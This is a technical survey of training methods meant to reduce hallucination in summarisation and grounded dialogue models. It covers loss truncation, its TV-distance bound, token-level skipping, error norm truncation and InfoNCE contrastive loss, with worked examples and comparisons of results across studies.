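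Training on TV is difficult because $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is unknown. A dialogue dataset usually contains one human response per turn, which is enough for log loss, since that needs only the model's own probability for the response, but not for TV. One workaround is a generative adversarial network (GAN), where a second network learns to distinguish human text from the model's, and the model learns to produce text that the second network classifies as human. GANs are difficult to train on text, and the output of the one Kang and Hashimoto tried was much easier to distinguish from human writing than the output of a model trained on plain log loss.

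### A bound that leaves out part of the data

Kang and Hashimoto looked instead for something easy to compute that puts an upper limit on TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, provides one:

$$|\hat p-p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}^2\le\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\hat p).$$

A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small TV. But a few references that the model can't produce make the right-hand side infinite, and then the inequality is useless.

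Their Proposition 1 avoids this by removing a fraction $c$ of the data. Write the reference distribution as $p_{\text{ref}}=(1-c)\,p_t+c\,r$, where $r$ describes the removed examples and $p_t$ the remaining ones. Then

$$|\hat p-p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}^2\le\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\hat p)+2c+c^2 .$$

To prove the bound, let $a$ be the TV distance from the model to the remaining data, and $b$ the TV distance from the remaining data to the full data. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the model to the full data is at most $a+b$, so its square is at most $a^2+2ab+b^2$. By Pinsker's inequality, $a^2$ is at most half the KL divergence. Removing a fraction $c$ of a distribution moves it by at most $c$, so $b\le c$. Since $a\le1$ as well, $2ab+b^2$ is at most $2c+c^2$.

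For example, suppose a model fits 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% zero probability. Its TV is 0.1 and its KL divergence is infinite. With the impossible 10% removed, the KL divergence is zero, and the proposition limits TV to $\sqrt{0.2+0.01}\approx0.46$. This bound is finite but loose, mostly because the proof replaces $a$ with 1 in the middle term, when $a$ is zero here. Stopping the proof before the squaring gives $TV\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}+c$, whose right-hand side is exactly 0.1 in this example.

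Because TV can't exceed 1, the proposition is informative only when $2c+c^2$ is below 1, which means $c<\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$. Kang and Hashimoto's main experiment used $c=0.6$, for which the constant alone is 1.56, so the proposition guarantees nothing about the model they tested. The unsquared version could still be informative at 0.6, but only if the KL divergence for the remaining data were below 0.32, and they don't estimate that divergence.

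This criticism holds only if 0.6 is the fraction of examples dropped, which it is. The paper's pseudocode describes $c$ as the "fraction to drop", and the corresponding argument in Kang and Hashimoto's released code is named "dropc". The appendix also fits this reading. In a small second experiment, on writing restaurant descriptions from structured data, the score for overlap with the references was 0.64 after ordinary training, 0.69 at $c=0.5$ and 0.72 at $c=0.9$. If $c$ were the fraction kept, $c=0.9$ would drop the fewest examples yet differ most from ordinary training.

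Even a tight bound would not guarantee faithfulness, because TV measures the distance to what people wrote, including their errors. In the earlier example, 70% of the references invent a hobby. If a model invents one with probability $q$, TV on that choice is $|0.7-q|$. Both TV and log loss are lowest at $q=0.7$. The advantage of TV is that it is only 0.7 for a model that never invents a hobby, while log loss is infinite. Any improvement in faithfulness has to come from which examples the method removes, and the proposition holds whichever ones it removes.

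### The training procedure

Finding the best set of examples to remove would mean searching an impractically large number of combinations. Kang and Hashimoto instead remove the examples with the highest log loss. Training has three parts.

1. **Ordinary training.** The model first trains on all the data with the usual log loss, which the paper calls hotstarting. At the start of training every example has a high loss, so the losses can't yet separate good examples from bad. The model also learns fluent English from examples that it will later skip.
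2. **A running cut-off.** The program records the losses of the last 10,000 examples and finds the value that a fraction $1-c$ of them fall below. It updates this cut-off every 10,000 examples.
3. **Skipping.** When an example's loss is above the cut-off, the program sets that loss to zero, and the example has no effect on the model.

The table shows the rule at work on ten invented headlines, in order of loss.

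| Loss | 12 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 24 | 28 | 33 | 41 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds facts not in the article | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $c=0.3$ | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | skip | skip | skip |
| $c=0.6$ | keep | keep | keep | keep | skip | skip | skip | skip | skip | skip |

The three hardest headlines account for 124 of the total loss of 260, or 48%, so removing them greatly changes what the model is trained to produce. Setting $c=0.3$ leaves in one headline with added facts, while $c=0.6$ removes all the headlines with added facts but also two without them.

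The program never checks a headline against its article. It recomputes every example's loss, so a skipped example can return if its loss falls below the cut-off. That may not happen often, because the model doesn't learn from examples while they are skipped, so their loss is less likely to fall.

### Gigaword headlines

In the main experiment, the model had to write headlines for news stories from Gigaword, a collection of about 3.8 million story-headline pairs. Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 of the human headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text supplied to the model. Under a model trained in the ordinary way, these headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 had added facts.

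High loss is therefore a useful but imprecise sign of added facts in this dataset. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found that on other datasets it can fail to separate examples with added facts from those without. Setting $c=0.6$ was also aggressive. If only 35% of headlines added facts, at least 25 of every 60 that the program skipped were sound.

The model was an LSTM, a type of neural network that transformers were already replacing. One copy trained on log loss for 200,000 steps. The other trained on log loss for 100,000 steps and then on truncated loss for another 100,000, with the truncated steps starting at a tenth of the first copy's initial learning rate. This difference in learning rates may have contributed to the results.

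### Quality and diversity

To compare the models, Kang and Hashimoto estimated TV with HUSE, a score introduced in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019). Crowd workers rate how typical a sentence is, and the average rating stands in for the unknown probability that a person would write it. A simple classifier then predicts whether a person or the model wrote the sentence, using the average rating and the model's log probability for the sentence divided by the sentence's length. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so a score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance and 0 means it is always right.

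HUSE has two components. HUSE-Q measures quality and is the same score computed with a classifier that uses only the human ratings. HUSE-D measures diversity and equals $1+\text{HUSE}-\text{HUSE-Q}$. It falls when the model's probabilities help the classifier distinguish the model's text from human text. A model that wrote the same excellent headline every time would have a high HUSE-Q because raters would see nothing wrong with it. The classifier could still identify the headline by its unusually high probability, which would lower HUSE-D.

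Kang and Hashimoto computed the scores from 312 articles, with nine raters per headline. In the table, full sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Top-p sampling does the same but excludes the least likely words, and beam search looks for the most probable headline as a whole.

| Training | Generation | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Full sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
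| Log loss | Top-p sampling (0.9) | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Log loss | Beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Truncation | Full sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Truncation | Rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The two rows with full sampling give the fairest test of truncation because they differ only in training. With truncation, quality rose from 0.58 to 0.70 and diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Top-p sampling achieved similar quality but reduced diversity much more. The overall rise in HUSE, from 0.55 to 0.58, could be chance, since with 312 articles each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.04. The rise in quality is probably real, but raters judged how typical each headline was, so their ratings are at best indirect evidence about faithfulness.

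### Rejection sampling at generation time

The last row of the table adds a second technique, which Kang and Hashimoto call sequence-level rejection sampling. The trained model generates $N$ headlines for an article, and the program picks one at random from the fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest log loss. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so with 100 candidates the program chooses among the ten most probable. This procedure relies entirely on the model's own probabilities, whereas the controlled resampling that Rashkin and colleagues used for dialogue compares the output with the source.

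The paper's examples suggest that the technique removes garbled text as well as errors. For a story about the fund Fidelity raising its stake in the sportswear maker Puma, the technique kept "Fidelity increases stake in Puma" and rejected "Boost higher first-half stake in Puma says Puma". For a story about two people testing positive for bird flu in Turkey, it rejected a headline in which two officials "fail to get good for bird flu".

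Rejection sampling affected both components of HUSE more than truncation did, raising quality by a further 0.22 and lowering diversity by 0.76. Temperature sampling, a simpler technique, may do better. At temperatures below 1, it makes a model's likely words even likelier. Hashimoto and colleagues had earlier tested it on a Gigaword headline model. At the normal temperature of 1, quality was 0.58 and diversity 0.95, almost the same as for Kang and Hashimoto's log-loss model. At 0.7, quality was 0.92 and diversity 0.34. This matches the quality of truncation with rejection sampling and keeps nearly three times the diversity, with no change to training.

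Kang and Hashimoto argue that mixing outputs from their two settings beats all their baselines on both quality and diversity, but the baselines didn't include sampling at a lower temperature. Truncation alone compares more favorably with lower-temperature sampling. If mixtures fall on a straight line between their components, as their argument assumes, a mixture of outputs at temperatures 1 and 0.7 with a quality of 0.70 would have a diversity of about 0.73, compared with 0.88 for the truncated model.

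### Which technique made the headlines more factual

A separate survey measured factual accuracy. For each of 312 articles, two crowd workers scored how much of a headline's information the article contained, with higher scores meaning more.

| Headlines | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Truncation with rejection sampling | 3.79 |
| Human | 3.63 |
| Log loss, beam search | 3.51 |
| Log loss, top-p sampling (0.4) | 3.42 |
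| Log loss, top-k sampling (2) | 3.29 |
| Log loss, full sampling | 2.96 |

Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely words, and here $k$ is two. With standard errors of 0.05 or 0.06, the lead over beam search is clear but the lead over human headlines is borderline, and Kang and Hashimoto claim only to match the human headlines.

The survey can't show how much of this gain is due to truncation, because it didn't score the truncated model with full sampling or the log-loss model with rejection sampling. It does show that favouring probable headlines helps a great deal by itself. Beam search on the log-loss model scored 0.55 more than full sampling, two thirds of the 0.83 gained by truncation and rejection together. The remaining 0.28 may come from truncation, or rejection sampling may be a better way than beam search to pick a probable headline.

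The truncated model's unfiltered headlines are available only as examples. For an article reporting that floods in southern Africa had killed people and made others homeless, full sampling from the log-loss model produced one headline about an earthquake and another about "child farming". Both of the truncated model's headlines were about the floods, but one described people as "evacuated" rather than homeless, which is still a hallucination under the strict definition of faithfulness.

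### Why easily predicted headlines are more faithful

A model trained with loss truncation can be more factual than the headlines it learned from. Kang and Hashimoto explain that truncation biases the model towards "easily predicted (and likely factually accurate) titles". In one of their examples from the data, an article states that Sichuan province has decided to build a high-tech industrial belt, and its headline is "Sichuan to Build High-Tech Industrial". All five words occur in the article, so a model that has learned to reuse its input can predict them easily. In another example, the article states that Donna Shalala is sporting a moustache to promote public health, and the headline is "Milk on Her Lip Shalala Raises Eyebrows". Only her name occurs in the article.

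A model can't be expected to predict the milk from that sentence. But a headline can also be hard to predict because its writer put the article's actual content in new words. The loss is high in both cases, so dropping the hardest examples should reduce rewording as well as invented details. Rejection sampling then favors predictable text a second time.

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, give this as a drawback of the method. They trained BART, a transformer from Facebook, to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Truncation alone, with $c=0.3$, raised the share of summaries that one automatic checker judged faithful from 22.8% to 23.9%, and another checker's figure from 34.6% to 36.4%. The share of summary words that did not occur in the article fell from 27.9% to 26.8%. With $c=0.5$, the checkers' figures were 24.5%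 and 37.5%. Automatic checkers tend to favour copied wording, so some of the improvement in faithfulness may not be real.

Long examples can also be hard, because each word adds to the total loss. The averages of 34.3 and 20.5 for Gigaword must be totals for whole headlines, since even a uniform random guess among 50,000 words gives a loss of only 10.8 per word. Ji and colleagues trained BART to write stories from a title and found that truncation cut the stories' average length from 511 to 384, which they attribute to the removal of long examples. The stories also became more repetitive, and their score for overlap with human stories fell from 27.9 to 19.5. But on Gigaword, the same study found small gains in overlap, with the best results at $c=0.2$, a third of the fraction that Kang and Hashimoto dropped. Dialogue lies somewhere between these tasks. A grounded response has a source to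 follow, as a headline does, but there are many good ways to reply, and truncation is most likely to drop the longer or less expected ones.

### Bounded losses for single words

Ji and colleagues propose reducing the weight of unlikely words and keeping the rest of the example. They multiply the log loss of each token by

$$\frac{p}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,p},$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the reference token and $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0$ every token has a weight of 1, which is ordinary log loss. At $\gamma=0.8$, their best setting for headlines, a token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.56. The formula would give a token with probability 0.01 almost no weight, but they impose a minimum of 0.2, because the probabilities are unreliable early in training. On Gigaword this brought the score for overlap with human headlines to 36.2, compared with 35.9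 for truncation and 35.7 for log loss.

At $\gamma=1$ and without the minimum, the method changes the model in the same way as replacing $-\log p$ with $-p$. That loss is bounded, since $p$ lies between 0 and 1. It differs only by a constant from $1-p$, which is the TV distance between the model's next-token distribution and one that puts all its probability on the reference token.

Researchers now use this loss on large language models. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026)

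 uses it alongside log loss to train models on long written-out reasoning, and calls it "recently popularized". Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared log loss with several losses that give less weight to unlikely tokens, including some with a cut-off, across eight models and 27 benchmarks. These losses consistently did better where the model was already strong at the task, and log loss did better where it was weak. That fits Kang and Hashimoto's decision to begin with ordinary training. Neither *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* nor the comparison by Li and colleagues is about faithfulness to a source, however.

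Whether the $-p$ loss would reduce hallucination depends on how common it is in the data. If we treat the hobby example as a single choice, the average loss is $-0.7q-0.3(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=1$, so the model would learn to invent a hobby every time, more often than the references do. If only 30% of the references invented a hobby, the loss would be lowest at $q=0$, and the model would learn never to invent one.

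## When a high loss does not mark a false response

Loss truncation can make a model more faithful only if references with invented content have higher losses than the rest. Among the 300 headlines that Kang and Hashimoto labelled, those with invented content did have higher losses on average. Later studies found datasets where the gap is small, and one where invented names are easier to predict than real ones.

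### The gap on five datasets

Flores and Cohan tested the assumption on five datasets. XSum and CNN/DailyMail pair news articles with summaries, Cochrane pairs abstracts of medical reviews with simpler summaries, and ASSET and MedEasi pair sentences with simplified versions. They counted a text as hallucinated if it contained an entity (a date, number, proper noun or, in the medical datasets, a condition) that was not in the source. This check misses invented claims that contain no such entity, but a program can apply it to both references and model outputs.

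Flores and Cohan took a version of BART already trained on XSum and fine-tuned it for one pass through each dataset. Before fine-tuning, factual and non-factual references had almost the same average loss on four datasets, for example 19.190 and 19.187 on XSum. On the fifth, Cochrane, the non-factual references had the lower loss, 8.4 compared with 9.1. After fine-tuning, the non-factual references had higher losses on all five, but the distributions still overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them.

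The table gives the average losses after fine-tuning and the percentage of model outputs with an unsupported entity. The last column is for a variant that counts only the loss on entities.

| Dataset | Loss, non-factual references | Loss, factual references | Ordinary training | Truncation | Entity-only truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEasi | 0.080 | 0.032 | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| ASSET | 0.055 | 0.034 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
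| Cochrane | 0.651 | 0.437 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.134 | 0.112 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| XSum | 0.049 | 0.043 | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 |

Truncation reduced hallucination on all five datasets, and it helped most where the losses of factual and non-factual references differed most. On MedEasi, non-factual references had 2.5 times the loss of factual ones, and truncation cut the hallucination rate by 87%. On XSum, they had 1.14 times the loss, and truncation cut the rate by 6%. The other three datasets fall between these two on both measures. The share of faulty references seems to matter less. In samples of 100 references from each dataset, Flores and Cohan found unsupported entities in 80 from MedEasi and 83 from XSum.

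The MedEasi result may be largely due to copying, since a sentence copied unchanged contains no unsupported entity. Truncation lowered the model's score on SARI, a measure of how well a simplification edits its source, from 40.5 to 32.6. XSum was a hard test for any method. When Flores and Cohan also deleted every XSum reference with an unsupported entity before fine-tuning, the hallucination rate was still 69.3%, presumably because the model had learned to invent names in its earlier training on the same data.

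The loss figures are odd. Random guessing would give a loss of about 10.8 per token, yet this model averaged 19.2 on a dataset it had already trained on, while its loss on entities there was only about 1.9. The averages may include padding, the blank tokens added to bring short texts up to a common length. Padding would hide differences between real words, so the lack of a gap before fine-tuning is weak evidence. It also doesn't count against the original method, which starts truncating only after a period of ordinary training.

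### Counting only names, dates and numbers

An invented detail can barely raise the loss of a whole text, as Cochrane's reference summaries show. Many of them state that "the evidence is current to" some date, although the abstract gives no date. A model soon learns the phrase, so only the date is hard to predict, and it takes up only a few tokens in a long summary. After ordinary fine-tuning, BART reproduced the phrase with an invented date, February 2019.

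The entities alone give a clearer signal. After fine-tuning, unsupported entities in Cochrane's references had an average loss of 1.59 per token, compared with 0.33 for supported entities in the same references. On ASSET the figures were 3.39 and 0.30. Flores and Cohan therefore ranked each example by

$$s = -\sum_{t\,:\,y_t \text{ in an entity}} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the source text, and skipped the whole example if $s$ was above a cut-off. This halved the hallucination rate on Cochrane and ASSET relative to plain truncation, but it did slightly worse than plain truncation on the other three datasets. On XSum the reason is plain. Unsupported entities there had a lower loss than supported ones, 0.95 compared with 1.35, perhaps because the model had memorised them.

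The gain on Cochrane came with lower scores on other measures. The score for overlap with the reference summaries was 44.7 after ordinary training, 37.6 with truncation and 21.8 with the entity-only variant. A question-based measure of faithfulness also fell, from 0.523 with plain truncation to 0.446 with the variant. One of the variant's summaries, of a trial in which doctors infused fluid into the womb, contains the invented term "transabdominal amniotics". This may be partly because $s$ is a sum. A reference that names many drugs and numbers can exceed the cut-off even if the source supports them all, so the model trains mostly on references that name few. Its outputs then have fewer chances to contain an unsupported name, which lowers the hallucination rate without making the remaining claims more accurate.

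The loss is less necessary when a program can check entities directly. On CNN/DailyMail, Flores and Cohan deleted only the sentences with unsupported entities from each reference summary. The hallucination rate fell to 32.0%, compared with 58.8% for truncation, and overlap with the references rose from 29.9 to 34.5.

### What models learn early and late

Losses also change during training. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved BART and a similar model, PEGASUS, at ten points during fine-tuning on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, a set of broadcast interviews. Each saved version summarised the same 800 articles from each dataset.

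The models copied heavily from the start. On XSum, whose references reword a great deal, BART's copying fell to about the level of the references within the first 10% of training. On CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, it never fell that far. To find out why, Goyal and colleagues compared the probabilities BART gave to the references with the most copied word pairs and to those with the fewest. On those two datasets, BART gave clearly higher probabilities to the references with more copying throughout training, but on XSum the difference was small.

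This supports the earlier concern that skipping the hardest examples removes reworded references along with invented ones. Skipping them would push a model further towards copying on CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum. The effect would probably be smaller on XSum, where Cao and colleagues found that skipping even the hardest 70% of examples lowered the share of new words only from 27.9% to 26.6%.

Models learned invented details later in training, and on XSum the rate of factual errors gradually rose, although Goyal and colleagues had expected longer training to reduce it. In one training example, the article reports a suspect package at a political office in Belfast. BART soon gave a high probability to the word "package" in the reference. It took much longer to learn "Party", which the article does not support, and gave it a lower probability.

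Truncation can therefore work only for a limited period. Early in training every example has a high loss, and late in training the model has begun to learn the invented content, so the loss on it falls. The XSum model that Flores and Cohan used may have been past this period before they started.

### Skipping single words

Goyal and colleagues applied the cut-off to individual tokens instead of whole summaries. Their algorithm trains normally for a set number of steps, then compares each token's loss with a percentile of the last 10,000 token losses. It skips tokens above the cut-off to improve factuality, or tokens below it to reduce copying, and still trains on the rest of the reference.

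For factuality, they trained BART on XSum for 10,000 steps and skipped the harder half of the tokens during the last 5,000. In one reference summary, the flanker Jack Lam will stay at Bristol, a rugby club in the Championship, on a two-year deal until 2018. The article gives neither the player's first name nor the end date, and the algorithm skipped "Jack", "until" and "2018". It also skipped "flank" in the unsupported word "flanker" but kept "er", which is easy to predict from "flank".

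To encourage rewording, they trained models on CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, with a cut-off at the 20th percentile after 3,000 of 8,000 steps. One reference summary said that the goalkeeper Dida had been "partially successful" in an appeal. The later steps skipped most of his name and job, which appear in the article, but kept "partially" and "successful". The resulting models copied much less and came close to the references' level of copying.

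Rewording could also introduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that NATO jets intercepted Russian aircraft nearing Latvian airspace. Ordinary BART copied this almost word for word, but the model trained to reword wrote that the Russian planes "flew into Latvian airspace", which the article does not support.

Goyal and colleagues, who present their main results as graphs, found that skipping tokens on XSum lowered the rate of factual errors with little change in copying, while skipping whole summaries did not improve on ordinary training. Cao and colleagues later tested the released token-level model with several automatic measures and got less favourable results. The fractions in the table are the shares of examples or tokens skipped.

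| XSum model | Faithful by FactCC (%) | Faithful by DAE (%) | Hallucinated entities (%) | New words (%) | Overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.8 | 34.6 | 17.2 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| Whole summaries, 0.5 | 24.5 | 37.5 | 16.4 | 26.7 | 43.7 |
| Tokens, 0.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 42.2 |
| Tokens, 0.7 | 27.2 | 41.7 | 19.9 | 24.0 | 35.5 |
| Rejection | 26.1 | 39.1 | 13.5 | 28.1 | 45.1 |
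| Rejection with penalty | 32.3 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 29.0 | 41.4 |

At a fraction of 0.5, skipping tokens did worse than skipping whole summaries on every measure, although different teams trained the two models. At 0.7, FactCC and DAE, two classifiers that judge whether a summary is faithful, both scored token skipping higher, but the model's summaries contained more invented entities and more copied text, and matched the references much less closely. The advantage of skipping tokens is therefore doubtful.

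Cao and colleagues point out that skipping a token in training doesn't teach the model what to write instead. If the reference says that a research centre received £12.8m and the article gives no amount, skipping "12.8" keeps the model from learning to write that unsupported number. But the model still learns to write "has been awarded £", and then it has to write some number.

Their own method, the last two rows of the table, adds a "reject" option to the vocabulary. With $p$ for the probability of the reference token and $r$ for the probability of rejecting, the loss on a token is

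$$-(1-r)\log\frac{p}{1-r}\;-\;\alpha\log(1-r).$$

The second term penalises rejection, and $\alpha$ is usually 1. A token with $p=0.01$ has a loss of 4.6 if the model never rejects, but only about 2.2 at $r=0.8$. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning where unsupported details tend to occur. The program never prints the reject token, but it can penalise candidate summaries in which $r$ was high, as in the last row.

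This was the only approach in the comparison that improved both faithfulness and rewording. When people compared 150 pairs of summaries, they preferred rejection with a moderate penalty to ordinary training by 39.3% to 23.3%. Its lead over token skipping, 32.0% to 26.0%, could be due to chance. Cao and colleagues applied the loss only to entities and left grounded dialogue for future work.

### Telling a surprising word from a wrong one

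A token can have a high loss because many other words would have done as well, or because the model is sure that a particular other word belongs there. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, separate the two cases by looking at all the probabilities. They skip a token if the distance

$$\lVert p - e_y \rVert_2$$

is too large, where $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $e_y$ puts all its probability on the reference token $y$.

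Suppose the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.01. If it spreads the rest evenly over 99 other words, the distance is 0.995. If it puts the rest on a single word, the distance is 1.40, close to the maximum of $\sqrt2$. The log loss is 4.6 in both cases. The distance therefore avoids marking a reworded phrase as false as long as the model spreads its probability over many words. On the labelled Gigaword headlines, the distances of hallucinated and supported tokens overlapped less than their log losses did.

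Error norm truncation helped most clearly in translation. When Li, Xu and colleagues added untranslated sentences equal to half of the original data, the translation score dropped from 36.5 to 28.6 with log loss, 29.4 with loss truncation and 32.4 with error norm truncation. When the added sentences equaled only a tenth of the original data, log loss did better than either truncation method. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, error norm truncation raised overlap scores by less than one point, and they did not measure hallucination.

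The same study tested the token weighting that Ji and colleagues derived from total variation distance, and it scored lower than log loss on CNN/DailyMail. Ji and colleagues had found that the best strength, set by $\gamma$, depends on the task. The best value was near 0.1 for translation but near 0.00001 for stories, which can continue in many ways. At that lower value, a token with probability 0.01 keeps 99.9% of its weight, so the method is almost the same as ordinary log loss.

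Another way to find harmful examples is to start from the model's mistakes. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) hand-corrected 20 news summaries in which BART had invented a person's name. They briefly trained one copy of the model on the corrected summaries and another on the faulty ones, then scored every training example by the first copy's loss minus the second's. An example with a high score probably encourages the mistake. They then trained a classifier on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples to pick out the data to delete.

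After Ladhak and colleagues deleted 50,000 examples and retrained, the share of summaries with invented names fell from 18.05% to 5.24%, and overlap with the references fell from 44.5 to 42.5. Their method still uses losses, but subtracting one model copy's loss from the other's largely cancels out whatever makes an example hard for both, such as length or unusual wording. The method needs written corrections, which FaithDial's edited responses could supply for dialogue.

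### Filtering data for large models

Recent work on large language models often filters training data by its familiarity to the model. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each training instruction several times. They scored an example as more familiar when the answers agreed with each other and with the reference, then combined this score with a quality rating to select examples. Selecting by familiarity alone reduced hallucination but made the model worse at following instructions.

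Training on the best 15% of one instruction dataset raised the average faithfulness score on four question-answering datasets from 39.9 to 48.4. Three other filters that kept the same amount of data raised it to between 44.3 and 44.9, so each gave more than half of that 8.5-point gain.

Such filters are meant to fix a different problem. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the errors that follow training on unknown facts as forgetting, in which the model loses facts it knew before, though the new facts can be true. In grounded dialogue, the source supplies the fact, so a filter that ignored the source could remove the responses that best teach a model to rely on it.

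Token skipping itself has greatly improved the scores of large models, though in mathematics. In their comparison of training losses, Li, Qiu and colleagues left out every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2, which is the factuality half of the algorithm by Goyal and colleagues with a fixed cut-off. The average score of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model rose from 22.7 to 38.2. The $-p$ loss made no clear difference in medicine, and on puzzles unlike anything in the model's earlier training it produced no exact solutions, compared with 35.2% for log loss.

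### Dialogue, where most references are hallucinated

The assumption behind truncation probably fits Wizard of Wikipedia badly, though this is inferred from reported hallucination rates, not measured losses. The audit for FaithDial found that 71.4% of the responses were hallucinated. Even if all of these had higher losses than the rest, skipping the 30% of responses with the highest loss would leave a training set that was 59% hallucinated, and skipping 60% would leave one that was 29% hallucinated. On Gigaword, where 35% of the headlines added facts, skipping 35% would remove them all if the losses ordered the examples perfectly.

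The real ordering is likely to be much worse, because a model trained on these data learns to assign high probability to invented content. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-2's responses were fully hallucinated far more often than the references, so the model must give such responses a good deal of probability. A faithful paraphrase about the face of a moving wave uses rarer words than a short claim to absolutely love surfing, and may well have the higher loss. If the faithful responses had the highest losses, skipping 20% of the data would remove nearly all of them.

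The refinements do not obviously help. A claim to love surfing contains no name, date or number, so its entity-only score is zero and the program always keeps it. Error norm truncation relies on the model's confidence, so if the model assigns high probability to a reply that mentions a hobby, the method would mark the faithful reply as the error.

A current large model might behave differently, since the loss on a response depends on the model as well as the data. If earlier training has taught it to stay with a supplied text, a response that invents a hobby could be less likely than a faithful one until fine-tuning makes such inventions more likely. In one of their experiments, Li, Qiu and colleagues set the cut-offs from the model's probabilities before fine-tuning. Doing the same for dialogue would at least keep the cut-offs from shifting as the model learned to invent.

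## The InfoNCE loss: learning to tell faithful responses from hallucinated ones

Contrastive training uses the probably faulty references that loss truncation discards. It shows the model a faithful response beside several hallucinated ones for the same conversation and rewards it for telling them apart. For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues added a contrastive loss called InfoNCE to the ordinary training of T5. Someone must first sort the faithful responses from the hallucinated ones, which the FaithDial editors had already done.

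### The loss

The model turns the context, meaning the conversation history and the source knowledge together, into a vector $\mathbf{c}$. It also turns each candidate response into a vector of the same length. The score of a response is the dot product of the two vectors, which is large when they are long and point the same way. With $\mathbf{x}^+$ for the faithful response and $\mathbf{x}_1^-, \dots, \mathbf{x}_k^-$ for up to eight hallucinated ones, the loss is

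$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{x}^+)}{\exp(\mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{x}^+) + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(\mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{x}_j^-)} .$$

The fraction converts the scores of the nine responses into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the faithful response's probability. If all nine responses have the same score, the loss is $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. It approaches zero as the faithful response's probability approaches 1.

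Choosing between finished responses doesn't teach a model to write one, so InfoNCE is an addition to log loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{log}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} .$$

The FaithDial paper gives neither the weight $\lambda$ nor the method for computing the vectors. The documentation for its released code, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists options for turning on the loss and limiting the number of negative examples, but no weight. Another option adds other responses from the same training batch as negatives, but the paper doesn't mention using it. In *CLIFF*, one of the two summarisation studies that inspired the method, Cao and Wang (2021) gave the two losses equal weight and averaged the model's last-layer outputs to get each vector.

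### The gradient, and why near misses matter

Let $s^+$ and $s_j$ be the scores of the faithful response and the $j$-th hallucinated one, and $p^+$ and $p_j$ their probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s^+} = -(1-p^+), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = p_j .$$

Training moves against the gradient. It raises the faithful response's score in proportion to the probability still missing from it, and lowers each hallucinated response's score in proportion to the probability that response has taken. For the context vector the gradient is

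$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{c}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\,(\mathbf{x}_j^- - \mathbf{x}^+),$$

so each step moves $\mathbf{c}$ towards the faithful response and away from the hallucinated ones, the most probable of which count most.

Suppose the faithful response has a score of 2 and all eight hallucinated ones have a score of 1. The faithful response gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+8e) \approx 0.25$, and the loss is about 1.37. Each hallucinated response has a probability of 0.09, and training lowers all eight scores equally.

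Now suppose one hallucinated response scores 2 and the other seven score 0. The loss drops to about 1.08, even though the model can't distinguish the faithful response from one of the hallucinated ones. The hard negative takes about 0.34 of the probability, as much as the faithful response, and each easy one takes about 0.05, so about half of the downward push falls on the hard negative. Lowering its score from 2 to 0 would cut the loss to 0.73, while lowering an easy one's score from 0 to −2 would cut it only to 1.04.

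In a conversation about surfing, a response about Gouda cheese is an easy negative, and training against it changes the model very little. A response about waves and the shore with one false detail probably scores almost as high as the faithful response, so it accounts for most of the update.

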